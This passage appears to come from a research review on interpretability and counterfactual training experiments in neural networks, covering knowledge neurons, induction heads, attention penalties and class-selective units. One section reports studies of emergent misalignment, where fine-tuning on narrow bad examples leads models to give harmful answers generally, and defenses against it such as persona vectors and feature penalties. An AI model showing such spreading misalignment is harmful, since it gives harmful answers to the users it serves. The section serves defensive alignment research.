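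On GPT-J, FiNE's edits succeeded 99.8% of the time, compared with 99.2% for ROME. On one test of side effects, 84.2% of the model's other answers stayed the same after FiNE's edits, compared with 37.4% after ROME's. This is a large practical improvement, although FiNE scored lower than ROME (545.7 compared with 600.0) on a measure that falls when text becomes repetitive. The results are weaker evidence about where facts are stored, because FiNE also changes fewer weights and trains the edit differently. Applying FiNE's procedure to other, equally active neurons would help show how much of the improvement comes from the choice of neurons and how much from making a smaller edit.

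### Neurons for grammar and neurons for wordings

Niu and colleagues also applied the original scoring method to grammar rather than facts, testing the agreement between words such as "these" and a plural noun. In BERT, one neuron met the criteria for every pairing of "these" or "those" with a noun. Another met them for 93% of pairings with "this" and 75% with "that". By several measures, grammar was about as concentrated in a few neurons as facts were, and it was concentrated in the same upper layers.

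The method finds a few high-scoring neurons for grammar as well as for facts, so finding them is not evidence of a special store for facts. This doesn't show that facts are spread out, either. Setting the plural neuron to zero also made the word "scattered" less likely. "Scattered" can describe a singular noun, as in "scattered rioting", but it appears more often with plurals, so the neuron seems to track which words occur together and not only a grammatical rule.

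The effects were also too small to change most answers. Zeroing the neurons for agreement overturned at most 5.2% of BERT's choices between singular and plural. For facts, Niu and colleagues cite tests by Yao and colleagues (2023) in which edits to knowledge neurons worked between 1.66% and 47.86% of the time, depending on the model and dataset. These results are compatible with the effects Dai and colleagues measured, because a 29% fall takes a probability of 0.60 to about 0.43, which can still be the highest of any answer.

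In *Knowledge Localization*, Chen, Cao and colleagues (2024) tested whether different wordings of a question lead to the same neurons. Dai and colleagues had kept only the neurons that wordings shared, so their procedure largely assumed this overlap. Chen and colleagues scored each wording separately, then divided the number of neurons found for at least two wordings by the number found for at least one.

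In LLaMA3-8B, all three scoring methods they tried classed the same 77% of facts as inconsistent. That figure depends on where they set the threshold, but the scores themselves are low everywhere. They averaged 0.03 for the inconsistent facts and no more than 0.19 for the consistent ones. Chen and colleagues then erased neurons for the inconsistent facts and scored the result from 0 (no success) to 1:

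| Neurons erased | Success on the original wording | Success on other wordings | Rise in perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Those found for one wording | 0.34 | 0.04 | 5% |
| Those found for any wording | 0.36 | 0.40 | 105% |

Erasing the neurons for one wording barely affected the others. Erasing the neurons for all the wordings had more effect, but it also damaged the model's ability to predict ordinary text. For the consistent facts, erasing the neurons for one wording affected all wordings about equally (0.28 and 0.30).

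Chen and colleagues conclude that most of these neurons are tied to a particular wording of a question rather than to a fact, and that attention determines which ones become active. When they weakened the strongest attention scores for one wording, the activations of its neurons fell, while those of neurons tied to other wordings hardly changed. This supports the claim about attention, but the same result would occur if attention simply carried the words of the question to those neurons.

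In *Darkness Visible*, Balogh (2026) found the opposite problem in the last layer of GPT-2 Small, where the same neurons scored highly for almost every fact. Eight of them scored highly on at least 16 of 20 prompts. Zeroing the top 20 neurons for each prompt raised the probability of the right answer by 8.0 percentage points on average, which Balogh takes as evidence that they route information rather than store it. The increase is odd because zeroing a single neuron with a positive score should lower the probability. The neurons may interact, or the ranking may have ignored the sign of the scores. The test covers only one layer of a small model, and Balogh leaves open whether the neurons in BERT store facts.

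### Neurons for entities, and more than one route to a fact

The best recent evidence for localization concerns people and places rather than single facts. In *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico*, Yona, Barzilay and colleagues (2026) looked for *entity cells*, neurons that activate strongly and consistently across prompts about different attributes of the same entity, such as Donald Trump's origin and role. In Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B model, the top candidate neuron was in the first six of 28 layers for 99% of 200 well-known entities.

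Multiplying the activation of Barack Obama's cell by −3 reduced a score for recalling facts about Obama from 1.0 to 0.123, while the score for Trump stayed at 0.996. Of the 200 cells, 131 passed a test of this kind. Yona and colleagues treat this as evidence that the cells are necessary for recall. But a negative multiplier adds an opposing signal as well as removing the cell's contribution, and that signal could disrupt recall even if the model could recall the facts without the cell.

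Their other experiment tests sufficiency. They replaced the name in a question with "X", as in "Who is the spouse of X?", gave X the average representation of an entity, and activated one cell. They used 109 questions that the model could answer when it saw the name. The right answer was among the five most likely next tokens in 63.3% of cases with the correct cell and 1.8% with a cell for another entity. The researchers chose the best of nine activation strengths for each entity, which inflates the result. But nine independent attempts with a 1.8% chance each would produce at least one success only about 15% of the time, so this choice is unlikely to explain most of the gap.

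The researchers often found the same cell for an entity when they misspelled its name or wrote it in another language, which suggests that the cells respond to the entity and not just to a string of letters. Some may still respond to part of a name, since the city of Madrid and the football club Atlético de Madrid share a cell, as do Troy and Helen of Troy. The causal effects were weaker and less consistent in the six other models tested. Even in Qwen2.5-7B, a cell that helps the model recall many facts about Obama doesn't store any one of them. Yona and colleagues describe the cells as access points to knowledge spread across other parts of the model.

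Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026), in *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, studied how language models process a name. They ran the prompt "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is" and, at the position of the name, replaced the activity in some layers with activity from the same prompt about Bill Gates. If the model still answered "German", it didn't need those layers to process Merkel's name. On average, the name had to pass through about five layers in LLaMA 3.1 8B and seven in Qwen3 8B, and these layers were often not adjacent.

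When the researchers let the search continue into later layers, they found a different working set for 80.1% of facts in LLaMA and 82.7% in Qwen. They conclude that models store facts across many layers, with considerable redundancy. The need for several layers is only weak evidence of this, since some layers may identify Merkel without containing anything about her language. But it could explain the results of Hase and colleagues, because an edit can succeed by changing any step that recall depends on, whether or not that step contains the fact.

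The alternative routes work when a researcher forces the model to use them. Hochman and colleagues don't know whether the model also uses them in ordinary runs, or whether they are leftovers from training.

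## How can training be rerun with one internal property changed?

Experiments on a finished network can't show whether it needed a given unit in order to learn, so an obvious next step is to look through its training checkpoints and see what developed first.

### Why checkpoints show only correlations in time

Suppose a certain kind of attention head appears at step 20,000 and the model starts getting grammar right at step 25,000. The heads may have made the grammar possible, but much else changes in those 5,000 steps, and some third development may have produced the heads quickly and the grammar slowly. The order of events rules out the grammar producing the heads, but it doesn't rule out a confounder.

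Ablating the heads at every checkpoint shows how much the network relies on them at that point in training, not whether their development drove the rest of the learning. *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a toy model that must make the product of three quantities match a target. In a simplified version, a, b and c are single numbers that start at 0.1, and their product should be 1. The loss, which measures the error that training tries to reduce, is ½(1 − abc)², so training increases a at a rate of bc(1 − abc).

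| Held at 1 from the start | Initial push on a |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.999 ≈ 0.01 |
| c | 0.1 × 1 × 0.99 ≈ 0.1 |
| b and c | 1 × 1 × 0.9 = 0.9 |

In an ordinary run, the three numbers hardly change at first and then speed up each other's growth, so the loss stays flat for a long time and then suddenly drops. A researcher who tracked a through the checkpoints would see it jump too, and might conclude that networks learn things like a suddenly. With b and c held at 1, a starts rising immediately and levels off smoothly. The jump came from the interaction between the three numbers, which the researcher couldn't tell from tracking a in the ordinary run.

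### What a second run adds

A *counterfactual training run* starts from the same weights as the original and sees the same data in the same order, but differs in one chosen respect. If Y is the outcome of interest, the effect of the change is

average over seeds of (Y with the change − Y without it).

The average matters because training is extremely sensitive to small disturbances. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) describes pairs of runs that shared a seed and differed only in one randomly chosen weight, which was 0.1% larger in one network. After 128 passes through the data, the two networks disagreed on 5.14% of test examples on average, compared with 5.19% for networks with different seeds. In short runs, changing the weight had much less effect than changing the seed.

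In *The Butterfly Effect*, Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) studied when training is sensitive to small changes. They trained a network up to a certain step, copied it, added a little noise to the copy's weights, and continued training both with identical data and random choices. To compare the results, they blended the two sets of weights. If the blends performed worse than the originals, the runs had ended in different regions of weight space. Changing a single weight reliably caused this early in training, but not later.

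This makes some counterfactual claims true but nearly uninformative. For example, suppressing a neuron's neighbour at step 100 might have prevented that neuron from becoming the dog detector. If nudging any weight at step 100 would also have made the dog detector form in a different neuron, the result would not show that the neighbour had a special role.

Sharing a seed also removes less noise than one might hope. Suppose accuracy varies between seeds with a standard deviation of 0.5 percentage points, and pairing removes none of this variation. The difference between two runs then has a standard deviation of about 0.7 points, so a gain of 1 point in a single pair could easily be luck. Averaging over ten pairs reduces the standard deviation of the average difference to about 0.2 points. Some outcomes vary less between runs than others. For example, two networks can be equally accurate even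 if they disagree on 5% of pictures. Testing claims about what a particular neuron does requires the most seeds.

### Four ways to change a run

| Change | How it works | What else it may disturb |
|---|---|---|
| Clamping | Hold chosen activations at set values at every training step | Other jobs the unit would have learned, and the input to later layers |
| Penalty | Add a term to the loss that grows with the unwanted property | Anything useful that happens to raise the same term |
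| Loss masking | Ignore the model's errors on some tokens | Everything else the model would have learned from those tokens |
| Different data | Add or remove examples that encourage the property | The content, difficulty and variety of the data |

Clamping is the most direct of these methods, but it is harder than it sounds. Singh and colleagues first tried copying the finished first layer of one network into a new one and training only the second layer. The new network learned much faster when the copied layer came from a run with the same seed than when it came from a run with a different one. Both copied layers did the same job, but their outputs lay in different directions of activation space, and the second layer's starting weights suited one better than the other. Singh and colleagues therefore clamped activations instead of weights.

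Penalties are easier to apply to large models, and researchers have used them to reduce class selectivity and to change attention. Researchers have also used masking to discourage copying, by ignoring errors on tokens that a model could predict by copying from earlier text. Changing the data is the least specific method, because a model trained on different text will differ in many ways besides the intended one.

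### What a sound comparison needs

A *manipulation check* measures whether the intervention changed the property it was meant to change. Without one, a null result could mean that the property doesn't matter or that the penalty was too weak to change it. Training can also lower the penalty while leaving the property in a form that the penalty doesn't measure, so the check should ideally use a different measure from the penalty.

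Researchers can vary the strength of the intervention, such as the size of a penalty, to test whether the outcome changes in step with the property. They can also apply the intervention at different times to test whether the property matters throughout training or only during part of it.

A *placebo* is a change of equal size that leaves the property alone. It serves the same purpose as the matched random control in ablation, but the butterfly effect makes it more important here, because almost any early change produces a different network. *Mode Dynamics* (Honarvar, 2026) gives a recent example, using small models that learn to continue repeated sequences. Honarvar found the few directions in which the weights moved most during training, then suppressed movement in those directions while the model trained. This lowered accuracy on new sequences, whereas suppressing the same amount of other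 movement in the same weight matrices did not.

Finally, the runs need matched compute. A clamped or penalised network may learn the same thing more slowly, so a researcher who stops both runs early can wrongly conclude that the changed network can't learn it. Giving both runs the same number of steps may not be a fair match if each step of the changed run involves extra calculation.

### Clamping an induction head

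Singh and colleagues applied clamping to *induction heads*, which find an earlier occurrence of the current token and promote whatever followed it. Their networks had two layers of eight attention heads each and no MLPs. Every training example showed two handwritten characters, each followed by a label, and then repeated one of the characters, whose label the network had to give. The labels changed randomly between examples, so the network couldn't memorise them and had to find the right one earlier in the same example.

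Accuracy stayed at about 50% for a long time because the network had learned to choose one of the two labels in its input, but not which one was right. Then the loss dropped suddenly and accuracy rose to 99.99% as induction heads appeared in the second layer. The strongest, Head 3, appeared first.

Head 3 is nearly sufficient for the task but not necessary. With every other second-layer head in the finished network switched off, accuracy was still about 98%. Ablating Head 3 alone lowered accuracy by only about 1%, because the weaker heads can together replace it, and ablating any other second-layer head had almost no effect. On the usual reading of an ablation, these single-head results would suggest that none of the heads matters much. The larger-of-two network has the same redundancy, with two units instead of eight.

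These results don't show whether the network needed several heads to learn. To find out, the researchers retrained it eight times from the same starting weights, each time with a different second-layer head as the only one switched on in that layer throughout training. All eight networks learned the task almost perfectly, but later than the full network did. Learning therefore didn't require any particular head or more than one head, although the extra heads sped it up. If the researchers had stopped these runs after the amount of training the full network needed, they would have concluded that several heads were necessary.

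The runs also show that the order in which heads appear can be misleading. In the full network, Head 1 was the second head to appear and the second strongest, but it was the third slowest when trained alone. Singh and colleagues suggest that the presence of Head 3 may have helped Head 1 form. Ranking the heads from checkpoints of the full network would therefore have given the wrong order for how fast they learn alone, even for this seed. All of these runs started from the same weights, so the ranking may not hold for other seeds.

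To explain the sudden drop in the loss, the researchers kept only Head 3 in the second layer and divided its work into steps. They clamped some of these steps to perfect values from the start of training and let the network learn the rest.

| What the researchers supplied | How the network learned the rest |
|---|---|
| Nothing | Long plateau, then a drop lasting about 200,000 iterations |
| Attention to the previous token in one first-layer head | Much the same |
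| The whole first-layer step | A sharper drop, lasting about 75,000 iterations |
| Copying the label to the output | A short plateau, then a drop lasting about 50,000 iterations |
| Finding the right label | A smooth curve with no plateau |
| The first-layer step and copying | A nearly smooth curve |

Singh and colleagues conclude that three subcircuits interact to produce the drop. One, in the first layer, attends to the previous token and carries it forward. A second matches the current character with its earlier occurrence, and the third copies the label to the output. As in the toy learner, each improves fairly smoothly when the other two work, but none is much use without the other two. Earlier accounts concentrated on the first two subcircuits and assumed that copying was easy.

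The same networks gave a different result when the researchers inserted the perfect values only at the checkpoints of an ordinary run. Copying then also seemed to develop in a sudden jump.

Changing the data provided a further test. With more kinds of character, the whole network learned later, and clamping showed that matching, but not copying, had become slower to learn. With more labels, copying became much slower to learn, but matching didn't. This is more convincing than simply comparing two datasets, because the clamps show which part of the network the change affected.

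The clamps had side effects. Forcing every first-layer head to attend to the previous token slowed learning severely, perhaps because some of those heads normally help with copying. Clamping the whole first layer also gave the second layer cleaner information than a real first layer would, which made the second layer's task somewhat easier. The evidence that three is the right number of subcircuits is the shape of the loss curves, and what counts as a smooth curve is partly a matter of judgement.

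### Penalising attention to grammatical neighbours

In *Sudden Drops in the Loss*, Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2023) ran a similar experiment on BERT, a much larger model. Some of BERT's attention heads specialise in grammatical relations. In "The bird builds ugly nests", for example, one head may link "nests" to "builds" and another may link it to "ugly".

These heads appeared abruptly between about 20,000 and 30,000 training steps. Soon afterwards, the model improved on BLiMP, a test of whether it prefers grammatical sentences to ungrammatical ones. This order suggests that the heads led to the improvement, but across training runs with different seeds, models with more of this attention were not better at grammar. Other researchers had already found that removing such heads from a finished model did more damage than removing other heads. Chen and colleagues considered this weak evidence,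 because a trait might be *vestigial*, like the human tailbone, yet too entangled with the rest of the network to remove safely.

They therefore changed the loss to

L = L₀ + λ × Σ γ(i, j),

where L₀ is the ordinary loss, the sum covers all pairs of grammatically connected words in a text, and γ is the largest attention weight between the two words. A positive λ penalises attention to grammatical neighbours and a negative λ rewards it. For suppression they used λ = 0.001. A separate measure of how well the attention pattern matched the grammar confirmed that the penalty worked. These are the averages over three seeds after 100,000 steps:

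| Attention to grammatical neighbours | Loss (lower is better) | BLiMP | Other language tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left alone | 1.77 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Rewarded throughout | 2.39 | 0.74 | 0.59 |
| Penalised throughout | 2.02 | 0.67 | 0.69 |
| Penalised for the first 3,000 steps | 1.75 | 0.75 | 0.74 |

Chen and colleagues' conclusion that this attention structure is necessary for handling complex grammar seems too strong. Guessing would score 0.50 on BLiMP, so the penalised models kept 17 of the 24 points that ordinary training gains over guessing. The researchers also say that the model eventually develops other ways to represent some of what it lost.

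The drop of 7 points is good evidence that the penalty harms grammar, but there are at least two possible explanations. The model may need heads that specialise in grammar, or it may need information from the words to which the penalty reduced attention. A word's grammatical neighbours are often the most useful clues to it for reasons other than grammar too, and the penalised models also became worse at predicting words and at other tasks. A control penalty on attention to the same number of grammatically unconnected words at similar distances would help distinguish general damage from a loss of grammatical structure.

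Rewarding this attention structure didn't improve grammar and made everything else worse, so performance doesn't simply improve with more of it. The network may need some of the structure without benefiting from more.

The effect of suppressing the structure depended on how long the suppression lasted. Suppressing it for the first 3,000 steps slightly improved the loss, which suggests that the structure competes with something else worth learning early on. I would not rely much on this gain. The researchers chose 3,000 steps because it gave the best loss, and the advantage was no longer significant after longer training. Suppressing the structure for much longer prevented it from ever appearing in its usual sudden form. Lifting the penalty at around 6,000 steps, during a different sudden improvement that the penalised models go through, produced the worst models.

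A model released later has had less time to train normally, so Chen and colleagues also compared the models exactly 50,000 steps after each release and found the same pattern. This removes the most obvious mismatch in training time, but it is still possible that any abrupt change to the loss at such a moment would do harm, whatever it penalised.

### Why language models become worse at predicting human reading

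People tend to read a word more slowly when it is less predictable. Researchers can therefore test how humanlike a language model is by calculating each word's *surprisal*, −log P(word | preceding words), and measuring how much adding it to word length and frequency improves predictions of reading times. The fit improves early in training, then levels off or declines, even though the model keeps getting better at predicting text.

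Earlier work had placed the turning point, where models best fit reading data, at about 2 billion tokens of training. In *Language Models Grow Less Humanlike beyond Phase Transition*, Aoyama and Wilcox (2025) suspected that the cause was the sudden appearance of specialised attention heads. They trained models in which these heads appeared at very different times, and on three of four reading datasets, the turning point shifted with them. This counts against a fixed threshold of 2 billion tokens. The link between the heads and the turning point is still a correlation, because whatever made the heads appear earlier could also have made the turning point come earlier.

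They next ablated every head, one at a time, in five models at five checkpoints each. If the specialised heads caused the decline, removing them should improve the fit. In one small model, removing a head tended to help more if it behaved more like an induction head (r = 0.7). But in another family of models the correlation was generally reversed, and more than half of the checkpoints showed no significant correlation.

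Aoyama and Wilcox add that none of the correlations survived a correction for the number of tests. That is hard to reconcile with their own figures, since a correlation of 0.7 across 48 heads should easily survive a correction for even 200 tests. The inconsistent direction of the correlations is a better reason to doubt that particular heads are responsible.

Their remaining hypothesis was that the appearance of the heads changes what the model learns *afterwards*, which no ablation could test. They trained two-layer models on 10 billion tokens with either Chen and colleagues' penalty on grammatical attention or a similar penalty on the attention pattern of induction heads. They used each penalty at strengths of 0.001 and 0.01.

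The researchers checked whether each penalty had its intended effect. One reduced grammatical attention to near zero, and scores on BLiMP fell further when the penalty was stronger. With the other, the induction pattern almost never appeared, and the models made less use of earlier text. The researchers had to apply this second penalty to sequences of random tokens, because they couldn't tell which repetitions in natural text encourage induction heads. Those models were therefore trained on extra data as well as with a different loss.

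By the end of training, models penalised for grammatical attention tended to fit human reading better than ordinarily trained models, at both penalty strengths. The penalty on induction gave mixed results, and at both strengths it made the fit worse on one set of reading data. The fit still declined somewhat in many of the penalised models. Aoyama and Wilcox call their results "somewhat inconclusive" about what exactly causes the decline, and suggest that the penalties may have suppressed only part of the transition.

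After the turning point, models fit human reading less well as they get better at predicting text. A penalty might therefore preserve the fit merely by holding back learning, for reasons unrelated to grammar. Comparing the penalized model with one held back by the same amount in some unrelated way would settle this.

### Intervening during fine-tuning

Repeating a model's entire training takes a lot of computation, but many questions concern *fine-tuning*, the much shorter training that adapts a finished model to a new task. One example is *emergent misalignment*, in which fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad examples, such as insecure computer code, makes a model give harmful answers on unrelated subjects. Some of the model's internal activity shifts during this fine-tuning, and researchers can repeat the process while preventing the shift.

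In 2025, researchers at Anthropic proposed changing one internal property during training by using *persona vectors*. A persona vector for "evil" is the average activation when a model gives evil answers minus the average when it gives helpful ones. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, explains that if the vector is added during fine-tuning, the model doesn't have to shift in that direction itself. Suppose that fitting the bad examples takes a shift of 5. Ordinarily, training changes the weights until the model produces that shift. If the researcher adds the 5 from outside, training doesn't need to change the weights to produce it, and the shift returns to 0 when the researcher stops adding the vector.

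Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues tested this independently on Qwen2.5-7B in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (2025). They fine-tuned the model on bad examples from four fields and measured how often it gave misaligned answers to general questions and to questions from the same field.

| Bad examples | General questions, ordinary fine-tuning | General questions, vector added | Same field, ordinary fine-tuning | Same field, vector added |
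|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 4.0% | 0.1% | 51.6% | 51.3% |
| Law | 25.3% | 1.0% | 22.7% | 3.9% |
| Medicine | 19.8% | 0.2% | 51.7% | 29.7% |
| Security | 26.3% | 1.8% | 16.8% | 6.2% |

The vector removed about 97% of the general misalignment on average. In three of the four fields, though, the model also learned much less of what the examples taught, so part of the benefit may come from weaker learning overall. A penalty that kept the model's outputs close to the original model's, without targeting any internal direction, reduced general misalignment by about 90% in each field. The result for code is the best evidence that the vector blocks something specific, because the model still learned the narrow behaviour in full there.

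Each of these scores comes from a single run. In a separate test over three seeds, the vector also interfered with reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good answers. Ordinary reinforcement learning raised a small model's accuracy on math problems from 66% to 91%. With the vector added at a strength of 1, accuracy stayed at 66%, and at a strength of 5 it fell to 38%.

Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026), in *BLOCK-EM*, used a design with better controls. They worked with *features*, which are directions in activation space found by a separate tool that breaks activations down into recognisable parts. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, they listed the 500 features whose activity changed most when the model became misaligned. They kept 20 of these that produced misalignment when pushed up in the original model and reduced it when pushed back in the misaligned one.

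Their penalty applied only when fine-tuning pushed one of these features further in the harmful direction than its value in a frozen copy of the original model. With fine-tuning on bad financial advice, general misalignment fell from 40% with no penalty to 21% with a moderate one and 2.8% with a very strong one, although 12% of answers were incoherent at the very strong setting. Penalising the same 20 features at an intermediate strength reduced misalignment by 93% on average across six subjects, while the model still learned nearly all of the narrow behaviour.

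Penalising 20 random features had no effect, but this is a weak comparison because random features may hardly move during fine-tuning, in which case the penalty would rarely apply. A stronger comparison penalised the 20 features that had changed most, whether or not they could steer the model. This worked only partly, so the features that correlated best with misalignment were not the best ones to block. Randomly swapping which direction counted as harmful for each feature also made the penalty less effective.

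With longer fine-tuning, the misalignment came back, reaching about 32% after two passes through the data under a moderately strong penalty. Patching activations from the original model into layer 20, where the penalty applied, removed it, so the harmful signal was already present at that layer. When Ustaomeroglu and Qu repeated their search on this model, they found other features in that layer that could steer it towards misalignment. Penalising both sets kept misalignment lower, though penalising only the first 20 features had prevented most of it in a single pass.

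## Does a network need neurons that respond to a single class?

Networks trained to sort photographs usually develop some neurons that respond mainly to one kind of picture, such as dogs or beds. Researchers have tested whether networks need these neurons in three ways, and the answer changed with each new method. They first removed the neurons from trained networks, then trained networks to have fewer of them, and later suppressed them only at certain points in training.

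### Measuring and removing selective units

Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, adapted a measure of class selectivity from neuroscience:

selectivity = (μmax − μrest) / (μmax + μrest)

Here μmax is the neuron's average activation on the class that activates it most, and μrest is its average on all the others. A neuron that averages 6 on dogs and 2 on everything else scores (6 − 2) / (6 + 2) = 0.5. A neuron that responds equally to every class scores 0, and one that responds to a single class scores 1.

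The index doesn't measure how much information a neuron provides about the class. Suppose there are ten equally common classes, and a neuron has an activation of 1 on five of them and 0 on the other five. It scores 0.38 and provides one bit of information about the class. A neuron that responds to only one of the ten classes scores 1 but provides about half a bit. Morcos and colleagues acknowledged this limitation and got similar results when they ranked units by their information about the class instead.

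Researchers set units to zero one at a time and recorded how much the network's error rose on new pictures. In a network that reads handwritten digits, a unit's selectivity for a single class barely predicted the rise in error, with a rank correlation of 0.095. In a network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, the correlation was −0.428, so removing more selective units tended to raise the error less.

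A unit's layer could confound this correlation, because units in later layers are more selective and ablating them does less damage. Morcos and colleagues therefore also calculated the correlation within each layer. Most of the negative relationship came from the early layers, and the later layers showed no relationship.

They chose zero as the replacement value because average values did more damage in these networks, the opposite of what one might expect from the work on language models. A likely reason is that many units in image networks are inactive on most pictures, so zero is a normal value for them.

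In *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018) objected that overall accuracy hides most of what a selective unit does. They took a network that sorts photographs into 365 kinds of place and removed a unit that responds to beds. Overall accuracy fell only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy on youth hostels fell by 23% and on bedrooms by 15%. A 23-point loss on one class lowers the average over 365 classes by just 0.06 points.

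For more than half of the units in the same layer, removing that unit alone reduced accuracy on at least one class by over 10%. Picking the worst-hit of 365 classes exaggerates the damage, since some class will always do badly by chance. As a control, Zhou and colleagues removed random directions in activation space instead of single units, and this did less damage to the worst-hit class. They also used units' selectivity to predict which class each unit's removal would hurt most. The predictor was right 38% of the time in networks they hadn't used to build it, compared with 0.3% for guessing.

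The two studies are compatible. Selective units contribute little to overall accuracy, partly because each one matters for only a few classes. Zhou and colleagues also found that removing a more selective unit reduced overall accuracy less but reduced accuracy on a single class more.

There were also hints that networks don't have to develop such units. When Zhou and colleagues trained the same kind of network with *batch normalization*, a standard step that rescales activations during training, its overall accuracy was similar, but removing a single unit reduced accuracy on any one class by less. Morcos and colleagues found that batch normalization lowers selectivity. But batch normalization also changes much else about training, so this is weak evidence about selectivity itself.

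### Training with less selectivity

Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity Considered Harmful*, changed selectivity directly by adding it to the loss:

loss = ordinary classification loss − α × average selectivity

They averaged the index over the units in each layer and then over layers, leaving out the output layer, which has to be selective. A negative α penalises selectivity, so with α = −1 an average selectivity of 0.35 adds 0.35 to the loss. A positive α rewards selectivity. They trained 20 networks with different seeds at each setting.

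| Network and pictures | Average selectivity, no penalty | Average selectivity, with penalty | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18, Tiny ImageNet | 0.35 | 0.22 | +2.0 points |
| ResNet18, Tiny ImageNet | 0.35 | 0.12 | No significant change |
| ResNet20, CIFAR-10 | 0.22 | About 0.09 | None |
| ResNet20, CIFAR-10 | 0.22 | About 0.01 | About −2 points |
| VGG16, CIFAR-10 | 0.35 | About 0.07 | −0.5 points |
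| VGG16, CIFAR-10 | 0.35 | 0.03 | About −1 point |

ResNets and VGG16 are standard designs for image networks, and Tiny ImageNet has 200 classes of small photographs. The gain in the first row, from 51.57% to 53.60%, is much larger than the uncertainty in either figure. A unit with an index of 0.35 responds about 2.1 times as strongly to its top class as to the others, and a unit with an index of 0.22 responds about 1.6 times as strongly. The most accurate ResNet18 networks were therefore still somewhat selective, and reducing the index below about 0.10 lowered their accuracy.

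A few units can also be highly selective even when the average is low. In the fourth row, however, at most about 2% of units can score above 0.5, because the average is only 0.01. These networks lost about 2 points of accuracy, so they classified nearly as well with almost no selective units.

Rewarding selectivity lowered accuracy even at the weakest setting tested. At α = 5, ResNet18's accuracy fell to about 25%, so high selectivity is not enough for good performance.

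In ResNet20, rewarding selectivity also produced many *dead units*, which never activate and so stop learning. Accuracy could have fallen because the network had fewer working units, but it still collapsed when Leavitt and Morcos repeated the experiment with an activation function that prevents dead units. Most units still responded to more than 80% of the pictures by the time ResNet20 had lost 5% of its accuracy, so the reward had not simply made most units inactive on most pictures.

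They also checked the manipulation with a measure that wasn't in the loss. For each unit, they took the pictures that activated it most strongly and calculated the share that belonged to the most common class among them. The penalty reduced this share too.

Penalising selectivity in only the first three layers raised ResNet18's accuracy and hardly changed ResNet20's. Penalising it in only the last three layers raised ResNet18's accuracy by less than half a point at best and lowered ResNet20's. Selectivity therefore seems more useful near the output.

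### Had the selectivity moved into combinations of units?

Training could satisfy the penalty without making the network meaningfully less selective. Suppose neuron P has an activation of 3 on cats and 2 on dogs, and neuron Q has 2 on cats and 3 on dogs. Each has a selectivity index of only 0.2. But the combination 3P − 2Q is 5 on cats and 0 on dogs, so the next layer can still compute a signal that responds to cats and not to dogs.

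Raising a neuron's bias would also lower its index. A neuron with an activation of 1 on cats and 0 on dogs has an index of 1. Adding 10 to both values lowers the index to 1/21, or about 0.05, and the next layer can subtract the 10.

Leavitt and Morcos checked this in two ways. The first used *canonical correlation analysis*, which compares two layers while ignoring any rotation, stretching or shifting of their activations. Penalised networks differed more from ordinary networks than from each other at every setting in ResNet20 and at all but the weakest in ResNet18. If the penalty had only rearranged the same signals, the two differences would have been about equal.

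This shows that the penalty did more than rearrange the signals, but it doesn't show that the penalty removed selectivity. For the second check, they searched each layer for the rotation of its activations that gave the highest selectivity. Before calculating the index, they subtracted each direction's lowest value, which also cancels any increase in the bias. The highest selectivity they could find fell as the penalty grew stronger, so the penalty had reduced selectivity in combinations of units as well.

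The exception was the last two convolutional layers, where the recoverable selectivity hardly changed. This makes sense because the output layer must calculate a separate score for each class from combinations of the units just before it. The result is therefore best read as applying to the earlier layers.

### Why do selective units appear at all?

If networks don't need selective units, it is odd that training keeps producing them. Ranadive, Thakurdesai and colleagues (2023) studied the training process to find out why, in *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training*. They used ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes and over a million photographs, and ResNet-50, a larger network with four main modules of several layers each.

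Selectivity rose sharply in all four modules within the first fifth of the first *epoch*, or pass through the training data. In the first three modules it fell over the next few epochs and levelled off, but in the last it stayed high. Ranadive and colleagues suggest that the selective units in the early and middle layers of a trained network are left over from the early peak.

They then removed units from networks saved at different epochs, either in random order or starting with the most selective. In the first and third modules, removing selective units did more damage early in training than later, while the effect of random removal hardly changed. This pattern was less clear in the second module.

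Even during the early peak, removing random units from these modules did more damage than removing the most selective ones. Selective units in these modules therefore mattered more early in training than later, but never more than other units. This may be because a unit that responds to one class in 1,000 contributes little to the other 999. The last module was the only one where removing selective units did more damage than removing random ones, and this was true throughout training.

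The main experiment used Leavitt and Morcos's penalty on the first three modules, with five training runs per condition:

| Penalty | Result |
|---|---|
| α = −20 from the start | Much worse, with no full recovery in 60 epochs |
| α = −20 from epoch 1, 2, 3, 4 or 5 onwards | About as good as ordinary training |
| α = −20 for the first four epochs only | Worse at first, but recovered by epoch 20 |
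| α = −1 from the start | Little difference |

A penalty that seriously harmed the network when applied from the start did almost no harm when first applied after one epoch. Ranadive and colleagues conclude that selectivity is necessary during a *critical period* early in training. In other studies, a critical period is a time when a disturbance does permanent damage. Here, the network recovered once the penalty stopped, so early selectivity can't be strictly necessary for reaching good accuracy. It may be necessary if the network must keep learning under the penalty.

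Chen and colleagues found something similar in BERT. Suppressing grammatical attention briefly at the start of training did no lasting harm, but suppressing it for longer did. Neither result fits the simple idea that the network must develop the property at one particular moment.

Rewarding selectivity during the first epoch or the first four epochs also lowered accuracy, even with α as low as +1. Ranadive and colleagues infer that ordinary training produces roughly the right amount of selectivity. But changing selectivity in either direction would also lower accuracy if almost any strong interference at this stage did harm.

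### Do the results conflict?

Leavitt and Morcos applied their penalty from the start of training and found that it helped or did little harm, whereas Ranadive and colleagues found that it could do serious harm. Much of the difference comes from the strength of the penalty. With α = −1 from the start, neither study found a large loss of accuracy. With α = −5, ResNet-50 did worse if the penalty began at the start than if it began at epoch 5, and ResNet18 had also begun to do worse at strengths beyond −3.5. The main new finding is that a very strong penalty does little harm if it starts later.

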